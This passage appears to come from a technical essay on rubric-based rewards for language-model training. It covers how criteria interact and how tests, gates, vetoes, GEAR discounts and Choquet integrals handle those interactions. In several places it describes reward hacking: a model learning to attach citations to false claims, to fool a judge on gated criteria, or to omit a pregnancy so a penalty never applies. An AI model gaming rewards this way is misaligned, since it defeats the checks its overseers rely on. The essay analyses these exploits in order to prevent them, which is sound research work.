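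The harm is greatest on questions the model can't answer. Suppose all four responses in a group are false and two of them have citations. The average reward is 0.115, so the cited responses have an advantage of about +0.12 and the uncited ones about −0.12. Training on this group can only teach the model to attach citations to false claims, even if the judge's verdicts are all correct.

The multiplicative form also fails here, because it assumes a utility independence that this evaluator lacks. Adding a term for the combination of truth and citation to the weighted sum does work. If T is 1 for a true claim and C is 1 for a citation, the formula 2 + 5T − 2C + 5TC reproduces all four utilities. It looks like the multilinear form, but the evaluator violates the condition from which that form follows. The formula works because, with yes-or-no criteria, a formula with a constant for every combination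 can reproduce any set of utilities.

The other solution is to rewrite the criteria so that a sum becomes correct, which Smith and Dyer mention for failures of difference independence. In this case the rubric could start from 2 points, add 5 for a true claim and 3 more if the true claim has a citation, and deduct 2 for a false claim with a citation. The totals are then 10 for a true claim with a citation, 7 for a true claim without one, 2 for a false claim without one, and 0 for a false claim with one. Shoham notes that any utility function can be written as a sum over some set of items in this way, but that in the worst case the number of items grows in proportion to the number of possible states. One pair of interacting criteria adds only a line or two to a rubric, whereas seven criteria that all interact could require more than a hundred lines.

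## Testing whether criteria interact

Before rewriting interacting criteria, a rubric's author has to find them. A rubric with seven criteria contains 21 pairs, and few evaluators have a ready opinion about each one. Four tests can help, and it makes sense to run them in order of effort, from a close reading of the rubric, which takes very little, to a regression, which can take hundreds of expert ratings.

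### Reading the rubric for conditions

The wording of a rubric often shows that its criteria interact. Words like "if", "when" and "correctly" suggest that a criterion depends on something else in the response. Some criteria, such as "explains why this dose is safer", also suggest an interaction because a response can't meet them without meeting another criterion. For each criterion, the rubric's author can ask what else must be true of a response for meeting that criterion to help anyone.

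*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) systematically maps the links between criteria, using only the prompt and the rubric, and keeps the map fixed for every response to that prompt. Some links are *prerequisites*. For example, a response should earn less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Other links are *activating conditions*. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives clinical advice.

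Three other kinds of interaction are common enough to look for. A *veto* is a failure that makes the rest of the response worthless. *Substitutes* are criteria that serve partly the same purpose, so meeting the second adds less once the first is met. *Complements* are criteria that each add something alone but add more together than the sum of their separate values. The table gives an invented example of each kind, with plausible evaluator ratings out of 10.

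| Interaction | Criterion A | Criterion B | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Facts are accurate | Cites evidence | 1 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Activating condition | Gives clinical advice | Says how uncertain the advice is | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Veto | Avoids a dangerous dose | Explains the treatment clearly | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Substitutes | Gives a worked example | Explains the general method | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
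| Complements | Explains what causes a bug | Gives code that fixes it | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

A prerequisite and a veto look the same when only two criteria are compared, but a veto cancels credit for every other criterion. A response with a wrong fact can still deserve credit for its tone or formatting, whereas one that recommends a dangerous dose deserves none. Activating conditions are easy to miss because they may not be in the rubric. For example, nobody writes "gives clinical advice" as a criterion if many good responses have no reason to give any.

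### Changing the rest of the response

Some interactions between criteria aren't apparent from the rubric's wording. To find them, the rubric's author can show the evaluator two responses that differ on only one criterion, with every other criterion met, and ask which is better. The author then repeats the question with every other criterion unmet. If the answer changes, no set of weights can represent the evaluator's preferences. Testing each criterion this way takes two comparisons, so a rubric with seven criteria needs 14.

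The bicarbonate rubric might well fail this test. It gives 5 points for applying the formula, a criterion it labels Essential. A physician will want to see the formula when the rest of the answer is good. But when the rest is bad, the safe dose is missing and the formula's result, 780 mEq, is the only amount given, so a physician could reasonably prefer an answer with no number. The formula criterion would then do harm only in answers that lack the safe dose.

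To test trade-offs, the evaluator answers a second round of questions, choosing between a response that meets criterion A but not B and one that meets B but not A. Each choice is made twice, once with the remaining criteria all met and once with them all unmet. This would expose preferences like those in the housing example, where a nearby transit line reverses the choice between farm and apartment. Seven criteria require 42 comparisons. Two of the remaining criteria may still have opposite effects that cancel out when they change together, so any that seem likely to affect the choice on a first reading are worth varying separately.

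People find it fairly easy to say which response is better. But their answers show only the order of the responses, and training also depends on how much better one is than another.

### Four versions of one response

To measure an interaction, the author writes four versions of a response: one that meets both criteria, one that meets only A, one that meets only B, and one that meets neither. Everything else, including length and tone, should stay as similar as possible. Experts then rate the versions without seeing the weights. The interaction is a *difference of differences*:

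D = (both − B only) − (A only − neither)

The first bracket is what A adds when the response meets B, and the second is what A adds when it doesn't. In a weighted sum, D is always zero. A positive D means the criteria are worth more together, and a negative D means they partly replace each other.

Suppose ten physicians rate four versions of the bicarbonate answer from 0 to 10, with these averages:

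| | No safe dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Formula | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The formula adds 2.5 points to an answer with the safe dose and takes 1.0 point away from an answer without it, so D is 2.5 − (−1.0) = 3.5. The safe dose adds 8.0 points to an answer with the formula and 4.5 to an answer without it, which also gives a D of 3.5.

Because each physician rates all four versions, the author can compute D separately for each physician. If the ten values have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their average is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.6. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence of an interaction, but it is too wide to give a good estimate of the interaction's size. The test is worth repeating on other prompts, since one clumsy sentence in one version could account for the result.

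The way raters use the scale can also make criteria that add look like substitutes. If the version with only the safe dose already scores 9, the complete answer can gain at most one more point. The formula, however, raises the rating in one column and lowers it in the other, and stretching the scale can't undo such a change of sign.

When the sign stays the same, the author can check D with a version of the 50–50 gamble. The author asks the physicians to imagine 100 colleagues asking the question and to choose between two outcomes. In the first, 50 colleagues get the complete answer and 50 get neither the formula nor the dose. In the second, 50 get only the formula and 50 get only the dose. On the ratings above, the first option averages 5.5 and the second 3.75.

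Each pair of criteria takes four responses to test, but pairs share some of them, so 29 responses are enough to test all 21 pairs in a seven-criterion rubric: one that meets every criterion, seven that each miss one and 21 that each miss two. A screening method from health economics needs only nine. *Notes to Online Appendices* (Feeny, Krahn and colleagues, 2016) describes asking people to rate "corner states", in which one attribute is at its worst level and all the others are at their best. For the rubric, that means rating a complete response, one that meets no criteria and seven that each miss one. If the criteria are additive, the seven losses from missing a single criterion sum to the gap between the complete response and the empty one. If the losses sum to more than that, the criteria are on balance complements. A sum equal to the gap doesn't prove that the criteria are additive, because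 complements and substitutes may have offset each other.

### Regression on expert ratings

An organisation that already has many expert ratings can estimate all the interactions at once, by regressing the overall rating on the verdicts and their products:

rating = b₀ + b₁c₁ + … + b₇c₇ + b₁₂c₁c₂ + b₁₃c₁c₃ + … + b₆₇c₆c₇ + error

As before, cⱼ is the verdict on criterion j. The coefficient b₁₂ is D for the first two criteria. Seven criteria give 29 coefficients to estimate: a constant, seven for single criteria and 21 for pairs.

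Detecting an interaction between two criteria takes much more data than detecting the average effect of one. If N ratings are spread evenly over the four combinations of two criteria, and ratings of equally good responses have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the interaction is 4σ/√N, twice that of one criterion's average effect. If σ is 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level takes about 70 ratings for an average effect of one point, about 280 for an interaction of one point, and more than 1,100 for an interaction of half a point.

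Real responses are rarely spread so evenly. If good responses tend to meet both criteria and bad ones neither, so that only 5% fall into each mixed combination, the test needs about 780 ratings instead of 280. An archive of ordinary responses therefore has the fewest examples of the combinations the test needs most, and some responses written to meet only one criterion do as much for the test as a great many ordinary ones. Judge errors also make interactions harder to detect. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, then in a balanced sample the estimated effect of a single criterion shrinks to 80% of its true size and an interaction to 64%.

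With 21 interactions and a 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based* describes the same difficulty with a health questionnaire of only six dimensions. The researchers had too few rated health states to fit the large number of possible interactions, and worried that which ones came out significant would depend on chance alone. They settled for one extra variable, which tracks how many dimensions are at a severe level, because earlier studies had supported it. A rubric author can likewise include only the pairs that the less demanding tests flagged, then check whether the extra terms improve predictions on ratings left out of the fit.

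### Correlated criteria can still add

Criteria that responses tend to meet together don't necessarily interact. Two criteria interact when the value an evaluator places on meeting one depends on whether the response meets the other. Suppose that of 100 answers about a drug, 45 list both its side effects and its interactions with other drugs, 45 list neither, 5 list only the side effects and 5 list only the drug interactions. The correlation between the two criteria is 0.8. An evaluator might rate an answer 7 if it lists both, 2 if it lists neither, 4 if it lists only the side effects and 5 if it lists only the drug interactions. Listing the side effects then adds 2 points whether or not the answer lists the drug interactions, so the criteria don't interact and a weighted sum is correct.

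The brake-pad instructions show the opposite case, in which criteria interact without being correlated. If separate coin tosses determined which versions had the right steps and which named the right pads, the two criteria would be uncorrelated, but the evaluator would still value the right pads more when the steps are right.

Correlation between criteria can hide an interaction. If a model's responses nearly always meet both criteria or neither, a weighted sum will rank them well, because the responses it misranks, those that meet only one criterion, are rare. Training can make such responses more common by teaching the model to meet only the easier criterion.

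### Interactions in how people value health

The best evidence that people's values interact comes from health economics, where researchers need a single number for a patient's overall health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) describes health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) fitted a utility function to the preferences of a random sample of people in Hamilton, Ontario. SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025) gives the formula:

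u = 1.371 × (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₈) − 0.371

Perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0. Because the attribute scores are multiplied, a problem with one attribute lowers the overall score less when the others are already poor.

*Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 1,037 people in Japan and includes results for the corner states, in which one attribute is at its worst level and the other seven are perfect. Moving a single attribute to its worst level lowered the value by between 46% and 63% of the distance from perfect health to the worst possible state. The eight losses summed to 450% of that distance, whereas they would sum to 100% if the attributes were additive.

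Their formula also gives a difference of differences:

| | Worst emotional state | Best emotional state |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| No pain | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Relieving the pain is worth 0.53 to someone who is otherwise well and 0.21 to someone who is deeply unhappy, so the difference, D, is 0.32. Subtracting the two separate losses from 1 would give someone with both problems a score of −0.14, which is below the score for death.

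These four numbers come from the fitted function rather than from direct ratings of those states, so they depend on how accurate the function is. A separate group in Hamilton rated 73 health states directly, and their ratings agreed with the function at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Noto and colleagues got 0.74 for 53 states, but neither figure shows that a sum would have predicted the ratings less accurately.

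Other researchers have found the same pattern. Feeny and colleagues list eight health measures, four general and four for specific conditions, for which the data supported the multiplicative form over the additive one. Feeny helped develop the HUI and is not a neutral reviewer, but the list includes work by other groups. Two widely used measures, the EQ-5D and the SF-6D, use additive scoring, but Feeny and colleagues point out that their developers improved the fit by adding special terms, such as an extra deduction when any attribute is at its worst level.

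*International comparison of experience-based health state values at the population level* notes that adding interaction terms has had mixed effects on model fit. One likely reason is that interactions are tiny when problems are mild. In the Japanese function, the mildest levels of pain and unhappiness multiply the score by 0.96 and 0.94. Applying both gives about 0.90, the same as subtracting the two losses (0.04 and 0.06) from 1. A sample of mostly healthy people would therefore hardly reveal an interaction, even one that is very large among the severely ill.

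This suggests testing a rubric's heavily weighted criteria for interactions first, because missing an Essential criterion is more like the worst level of an attribute than the mildest one. The health studies can't establish whether experts judging answers behave like members of the public judging health.

### Interactions in ratings of model responses

The evidence on model responses is less direct, and appears more favourable to weighted sums. In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score e-commerce texts from 0 to 10 on separate abilities, such as keeping to a length limit or showing empathy. They then tried several ways of combining the same scores to predict which of two texts retail practitioners would prefer. Some of these methods, including decision-tree ensembles and neural networks, can represent interactions without anyone specifying them.

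| Method of combining the scores | Agreement with people on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 86.2% |
| Random forest | 86.2% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 86.5% |
| Neural network (from LLM-Rubric) | 86.9% |
| Weighted sum with weights partly shared across tasks | 89.0% |

The flexible methods beat linear regression by no more than 0.7 percentage points, and a weighted sum gave the best result. The flexible methods should have had a larger advantage if strong interactions had often decided which text people preferred.

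This result has limits. The dataset has about 270 preference pairs per task and an average of about 15 abilities, which makes more than 100 interactions possible, so the flexible methods had little chance of learning them separately for each task. For a typical ability in a typical task, only 65 pairs differed by more than half a point. Liang and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, and they measured whether each method ordered a pair correctly, not how large the difference was. The result supports using weighted sums to rank the texts that current models ordinarily produce, but it provides little evidence about the odd combinations of scores that a model may reach after hundreds of updates.

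### Restructuring the criteria

A rubric author who finds an interaction may be able to remove it by changing the criteria. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, recommends working out why the preferences depend on each other, and then either dividing the attributes into components or replacing them with less dependent ones.

Two criteria often interact because they are means to the same end. In the housing example, a short drive and a nearby transit line are both ways of getting to work. Replacing them with a single attribute, commute time, removes the interaction, and the effect of commute time on the home's value may well be additive. Similarly, "gives the emergency number" and "tells the user to go to hospital" are substitutes, and a rubric could replace them with "the user would know how to get urgent help". But ends are harder to check than means,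 because a judge can search a response for a phone number but has to infer what a frightened user would understand.

Merging the interacting criteria into one is simpler. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes *conjunctive grouping*, in which several criteria count as one item that a response earns only by meeting all of them. This suits criteria that are worth almost nothing separately. It would be too harsh for the brake pads, because a response with the right steps but no mention of the pads would earn nothing, although the evaluator gives it 2 out of 5. A merged criterion with four levels, worth 0, 1, 2 and 5 points, would match the evaluator's scores exactly. Points from the rest of the rubric can then be added to it, as long as no other criterion interacts with the steps or the pads.

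Interacting criteria can also be merged in small groups, without merging the whole rubric. Bacchus and Grove show that an evaluator's utility can be a sum over overlapping groups of criteria. If the steps interact with the pads, and the pads with the tools, but the steps and tools contribute additively whenever the pads are held fixed, then the rubric can score the two interacting pairs and leave out the third pair. A seven-criterion rubric with three interacting pairs and no three-way interactions needs 10 constants (seven weights and three adjustments) instead of the 127 in the full multilinear form.

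Any change to the list of criteria calls for new tests, at least on the criteria closest to the change. *The impact of adding an extra dimension to a preference-based measure* found that adding pain to a health questionnaire significantly changed the estimated weights of the existing dimensions. Adding a criterion halfway through a project can also change weights that the experts have already approved.

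## Choosing a rule for criteria that interact

Rewriting interacting criteria requires someone who understands the rubric, and a training set may contain thousands of rubrics. A developer can instead keep the criteria and change the formula that combines the verdicts. Formulas differ in which interactions they can represent, how much information they need and how much a wrong verdict distorts the score.

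A short rubric about leg cramps is enough to compare the rules. Its criteria come from Lv and colleagues' examples, but the weights and answers are invented. The user plays a lot of soccer, has leg cramps and asks whether low potassium could be the cause. A blood test showed a normal potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L.

| Criterion | Weight | Complete answer | Brief answer | Misreading answer | Advice-only answer |
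|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that 3.9 is normal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Concludes that low potassium is probably not the cause | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests a muscle strain from soccer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds that warm compresses may help | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The misreading answer calls 3.9 slightly low but then says that low potassium is probably not to blame. The advice-only answer never mentions the blood test. Reading the test correctly is a prerequisite for the conclusion, so the misreading answer earns 3 points for a conclusion it does not support.

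### Masks and vetoes

A *gate* multiplies the weighted sum by a number g, which is 1 if the response passes some check and 0 if it fails:

reward = g × weighted sum

This suits a veto, but developers disagree about which failures should set g to zero.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images, and they label each rubric criterion Essential or Additional. Their *mask* sets the reward to zero if any Essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more Essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If reading the blood test is the only Essential criterion in the cramps rubric, the answer that misreads the test and the answer that only gives advice both get zero. The full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on the final answer alone, depending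 on the training data. But the method also changed how the judge checks answers, so the gain is weak evidence for the effect of the mask itself.

This mask is harsher than it looks because Yu and colleagues first rescale each criterion's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt. If the scores vary, only the best response can get a full 1. A response that comes a close second on two Essential criteria therefore counts as only partly meeting both and gets no reward.

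*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the veto for mistakes. If the judge confirms that a response has fallen into a pitfall, the response loses its credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. With the pitfall "calls a potassium level of 3.9 low", the misreading answer would score zero and the advice-only answer would keep its 0.30. A doctor would probably prefer this result, since calling a normal level low could alarm someone or lead them to buy supplements. Rubric authors still give each pitfall a weight of −1 or −2, but the weight has no effect under a veto. A judge call that fails for technical reasons doesn't trigger the veto.

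A milder version applies the penalty to only part of the rubric. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use software tools safely and groups the criteria into four dimensions: choice of tools, inputs to the tools, final response and helpfulness. If an agent violates a *non-negotiable* criterion, only that criterion's dimension receives a penalty score. Suppose the two potassium criteria form one dimension of the cramps rubric, the two advice criteria form another, and the penalty equals the dimension's lowest score. The misreading answer then loses the 3 points for its conclusion but keeps the 3 points for its advice.

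| Rule | Complete | Brief | Misreading | Advice-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mask on the Essential criterion | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall veto | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Non-negotiable criterion within a dimension | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Developers also use vetoes to stop a model from exploiting flaws in the reward. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria that forbid specific exploits and multiplies the reward by the verdict on each one. It cites Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper on "rubric anchors" as an earlier success with veto-style rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-Preview, a model trained with rubric anchors, improved on its base model in several open-ended benchmarks but did worse on two instruction-following tests. The comparison covers the whole training method, so it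 can't show what the veto contributed.

A veto should not pay a model for avoiding the exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a one-sided rule for this reason:

new reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the reward from a model of human preferences, and v is 1 if a checker detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise. A detected exploit cancels a positive reward, but avoiding exploits adds nothing. By contrast, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively, which rewards a response for each mistake it avoids, and the easiest way to avoid mistakes is to say very little.

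### When every criterion must hold

The strictest gate gives credit only to a response that meets every criterion:

reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

An all-or-nothing rule, which gives credit only when every criterion is met, suits tasks where a partly correct result is useless, such as a form that an office will reject if any field is wrong. Under this rule, the weights don't affect the score. In the cramps example, the complete answer scores 1 and the other three score 0, even though the brief answer is a good reply to the user's question.

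The main drawback of the all-must-hold rule is that most responses tie at zero. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts with four to nine criteria each. Before training, the model's average rubric score on 81 validation prompts was 0.756, but only 21 responses met every criterion. The rule would have given the other 60 a zero, whether they missed one criterion or all of them.

Ties are a particular problem for GRPO, because a group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal. If every prompt were equally hard, and 21 in 81 responses were perfect, about 9% of groups of eight would contain no perfect response. The real share would be higher because failures tend to cluster on hard prompts, where the model has most to learn. In the *Autorubric* run, training on the ordinary rubric score raised the number of perfect responses from 21 to 30. The researchers picked the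 best checkpoint using the same 81 prompts, which inflates the result a little. Still, training with partial credit can evidently produce more perfect responses, even if only perfect responses are useful.

Loye and colleagues compared their rubric reward with an earlier reward that multiplies yes-or-no checks. For example, on a harmful request the agent had to finish its reply, refuse and call no tools. On Qwen3-8B, training on the product cut the average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 24.2%, while training on the rubric reward cut it to 15.9%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training on the product collapsed with all three random seeds, and the model repeated itself or stopped calling tools. The two rewards also check different things, so multiplication may not be the only reason the product did worse.

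### Softening "and" with logarithms

Developers faced a similar problem before they trained on rubrics. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted a model to be both helpful and harmless, and had a separate reward model for each property. They combined the scores like this:

reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁*) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ*)

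Here rᵢ is the response's score from reward model i, and rᵢ* is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference rᵢ − rᵢ* into the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. If the judgements of the different properties are independent for any given response, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

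Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The sum of the raw reward-model scores is the same for both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, which favours the balanced response. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the probabilities beat the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores.

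The same idea applies to a rubric judge that returns probabilities, by summing log pᵢ over the criteria. If the judge gives 0.95 to each criterion an answer meets and 0.05 to each one it misses, the complete answer scores −0.2, the misreading answer −3.1, and the brief and advice-only answers −6.1 each. The misreading answer comes second because it misses only one criterion. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the terms and adjust the reference responses instead, so someone must choose a suitable standard for each property.

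The log-sigmoid sum therefore suits a few requirements of similar importance that a response can satisfy to different degrees. It can't represent the link between reading the blood test and drawing the conclusion, because it treats the judgements as independent. It also has no lower limit, so a judge that wrongly gives a criterion a probability of 0.001 lowers the score by 6.9, which is more than the gap between the complete answer and the advice-only one.

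### Discounting credit that lacks support

Lv and colleagues call the problem with the misreading answer *false credit propagation*. It occurs when a criterion adds credit or a penalty even though the condition that would justify it is missing, and it can happen even if every verdict is correct. The usual instructions for writing rubrics can lead to this problem. For example, Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to include an Essential criterion for the final answer, an Important one for the reasoning that leads to it and an Optional one for brevity, so a short wrong answer can earn credit for being short.

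GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards) reduces the credit for a criterion if another criterion it depends on isn't met. Before training, a small language model labels each criterion as a core requirement, an extra, a penalty or a condition that determines whether other criteria apply. These roles limit which links are possible. For example, an extra can't be a prerequisite for a core requirement. The model then identifies which of the remaining pairs are linked and how, and a program removes any loops. HealthBench rubrics average about 11 links for 11 or 12 criteria.

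| Link | Condition | Dependent criterion | Share kept if the condition is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0 |

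During training, the judge gives each criterion i a probability pᵢ that the response meets it. If the criterion depends on nothing else, its adjusted value qᵢ is just pᵢ. If it depends on criterion j, the adjusted value is

qᵢ = pᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λ]

where λ is the share kept. A criterion that depends on several others gets one bracket for each, all multiplied together. The reward is the usual weighted sum with qᵢ in place of the verdict, divided by the total of the positive weights.

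In the misreading answer, the value for reading the test is 0, so the value for the conclusion is 1 × [0 + 1 × 0.2] = 0.2. The conclusion earns 0.6 points instead of 3, and the reward falls from 0.60 to 0.36. The other three answers keep their scores. If the four answers formed a GRPO group, the misreading answer's advantage would change from −0.05 to −0.23, so training would discourage it much more strongly.

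Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each reward rule, using the same rubrics, judge and links. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs, with final scores from a larger judge. *Hard gating* uses GEAR's links but counts a dependent criterion either fully or not at all.

| Reward rule | HealthBench-500 (medicine) | WritingBench (writing) | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
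| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, and the gaps are large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was less than one point. The score depends on which criteria are linked. When Lv and colleagues rewired the links at random, the HealthBench score fell to 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum. With the correct links but the same discount for all of them, it was 60.4. People who compared 250 pairs of responses blind preferred GEAR's in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

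GEAR also scored higher than the weighted sum under HealthBench's official scoring, with an average of 61.5 against 55.2 over the two models. This is surprising because the official score is itself a plain sum of points, which should have favored the model trained on a weighted sum. GEAR may partly correct for the judge's errors. If a small judge marks a response as drawing the right conclusion but misreading the test, one of those verdicts may well be wrong, and GEAR gives the conclusion less influence.

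Lv and colleagues tested a simpler fix that kept the weighted sum but wrote the same conditions into the wording of the dependent criteria. The average score over both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the improvement from GEAR, which reached 73.3. A team that can't change its training code could start with this fix.

GEAR discounts penalties in the same way as credit. In the pregnancy example, the condition is a statement in the response, so a response that ignores the pregnancy and recommends an unsafe drug escapes the penalty altogether. Training could then teach a model to leave the pregnancy out. Penalties for dangerous advice should depend on facts in the prompt or be exempt from discounting.

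The links can also be wrong. Two annotators checked 180 of them and accepted 92%, but nobody measured how many links the model had missed.

### Why hard gates can do worse than a plain sum

Hard gating removed all the unsupported credit that Lv and colleagues measured, yet it trained worse models than a rule that removed none. One reason is that it turns small differences in the judge's confidence into large differences in reward. Suppose the judge gives a probability close to 0.5 that the complete answer reads the blood test correctly. A hard gate allows the 3 points for the conclusion if the probability is just above 0.5 and blocks them if it is just below, which changes the reward from about 0.80 to about 0.50. GEAR gives about 0.68 in both cases.

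Lv and colleagues also tried stronger discounts. Raising each λ to the fourth power reduces the share kept to 0.13 for weak prerequisites and 0.0016 for strong ones, which is almost complete suppression, but the judge's probabilities still enter the formula smoothly. With these discounts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.0, compared with 66.4 for the weighted sum and 64.0 for hard gating. Much of the harm from hard gating therefore seems to come from its sharp threshold rather than from strong discounting.

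Errors also accumulate when one reward depends on several verdicts. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. With seven criteria and independent errors, a judge with 95% accuracy would pass a perfect response only 70% of the time under the all-must-hold rule. Under a weighted sum, a wrong verdict changes the score by only that criterion's weight. In the cramps rubric, a mistake about the blood test would lower the complete answer's score from 1.00 to 0.60 under the weighted sum and to zero under the mask.

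Mistakes in the response's favour are more dangerous in training, because the model can learn to cause them. A gate makes the whole reward depend on a few verdicts, so fooling the judge on those raises the reward more than fooling it on anything else. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on responses written to deceive it, and it wrongly gave credit 18% of the time. A gate is therefore safest on a criterion that a program can check exactly, such as whether an agent called a forbidden tool.

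Soft discounts can also remove credit that a response deserves. Where the judge found that a response met both a criterion and its condition, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, and hard gating kept 19%. GEAR's formula keeps at least half the score when a criterion has a single condition that depends on nothing else, so the larger losses must come from long chains of links and from criteria with several conditions. On 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%.

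### The Choquet integral

GEAR cannot represent substitutes. The *Choquet integral*, a more general tool from decision analysis, can represent them by giving a weight to every combination of criteria. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) calls it the best-known method for criteria that are not mutually preferentially independent.

If all the criteria are yes-or-no, the score is simply the weight of the set of criteria that the response meets. For graded scores, sort them from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, and compute

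score = x₍₁₎μ(A₁) + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎)μ(A₂) + … + (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎)μ(Aₙ)

Here the set Aᵢ contains the criterion with the i-th lowest score and every criterion ranked above it, and μ(Aᵢ) is the weight of that set. The full set has weight 1 and the empty set has weight 0.

A Choquet integral gives a weight to every subset of the criteria. The weights for the empty set and the full set are fixed, which leaves 126 to choose for seven criteria, about as many as in the multilinear form. A *2-additive* version needs only one weight for each criterion and one for each pair. *BACQ* (2024) explains that a complementary pair adds a term for the lower of its two scores, and a redundant pair adds a term for the higher.

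GEAR's discount has the same effect as one of these terms when the verdicts are yes or no. In the cramps rubric, the conclusion would add 0.06 on its own and another 0.24 if the response also reads the test correctly. The answer that misreads the test again scores 0.36.

When two criteria are substitutes, the scoring rule needs a term for the higher of their two scores. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points for a worked example, 4 for a general method and 6 for both. A rule that gives 2 points for the example, 1 for the method and 3 more if at least one is present reproduces all three values.

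The Choquet integral can represent vetoes too, as *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) notes. To make the blood test a veto, the developer would give zero weight to every set of criteria without it. However, *RIGA* (2023) points out that adding a criterion to a set can never reduce the set's weight. So a Choquet integral can't represent the case where a citation makes a false claim worse, unless someone rewrites the criterion. For graded criteria, taking the lower of two scores also assumes that 0.6 for accuracy means the same as 0.6 for clarity, which is hard to establish.

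*CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that researchers have learned the weights from examples instead of writing them by hand, and have built Choquet integrals into neural networks. The 2-additive version also has a simple formula for each criterion's average contribution to the score, so a person can still inspect how the weights affect it. Nobody seems to have used a Choquet integral to train a language model on rubrics yet, and there is no direct evidence of how it would compare with GEAR.

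### What a holistic score gives up

With a holistic score, the judge decides how to combine the criteria, so the score can in principle account for any interaction the judge notices, including the harmful citation. But without a formula, one judge might rate the misreading answer 3 out of 10 because its conclusion lacks support, while another might rate it 6 because most of its advice is sound.

With separate verdicts, a developer can see which criterion lost a response points, correct a wrong verdict, and change a weight and recalculate old rewards without calling the judge again. A holistic score of 6 allows none of this, because it may reflect one serious mistake that the judge did not fully penalize or several minor ones. If the model starts producing odd responses, the scores don't show which criterion it has learned to exploit. Labelling the criteria may not help, because nothing forces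 the judge to treat an Essential criterion as more important than an Optional one.

It is unclear whether this loss also makes training worse. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that grading each criterion gives a model more useful feedback than a single overall score. Loye and colleagues found that a safety model's single verdict of safe or unsafe reduced risk less than their rubric did, but that verdict had only two levels and used no rubric. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the holistic score did better than the weighted sum.

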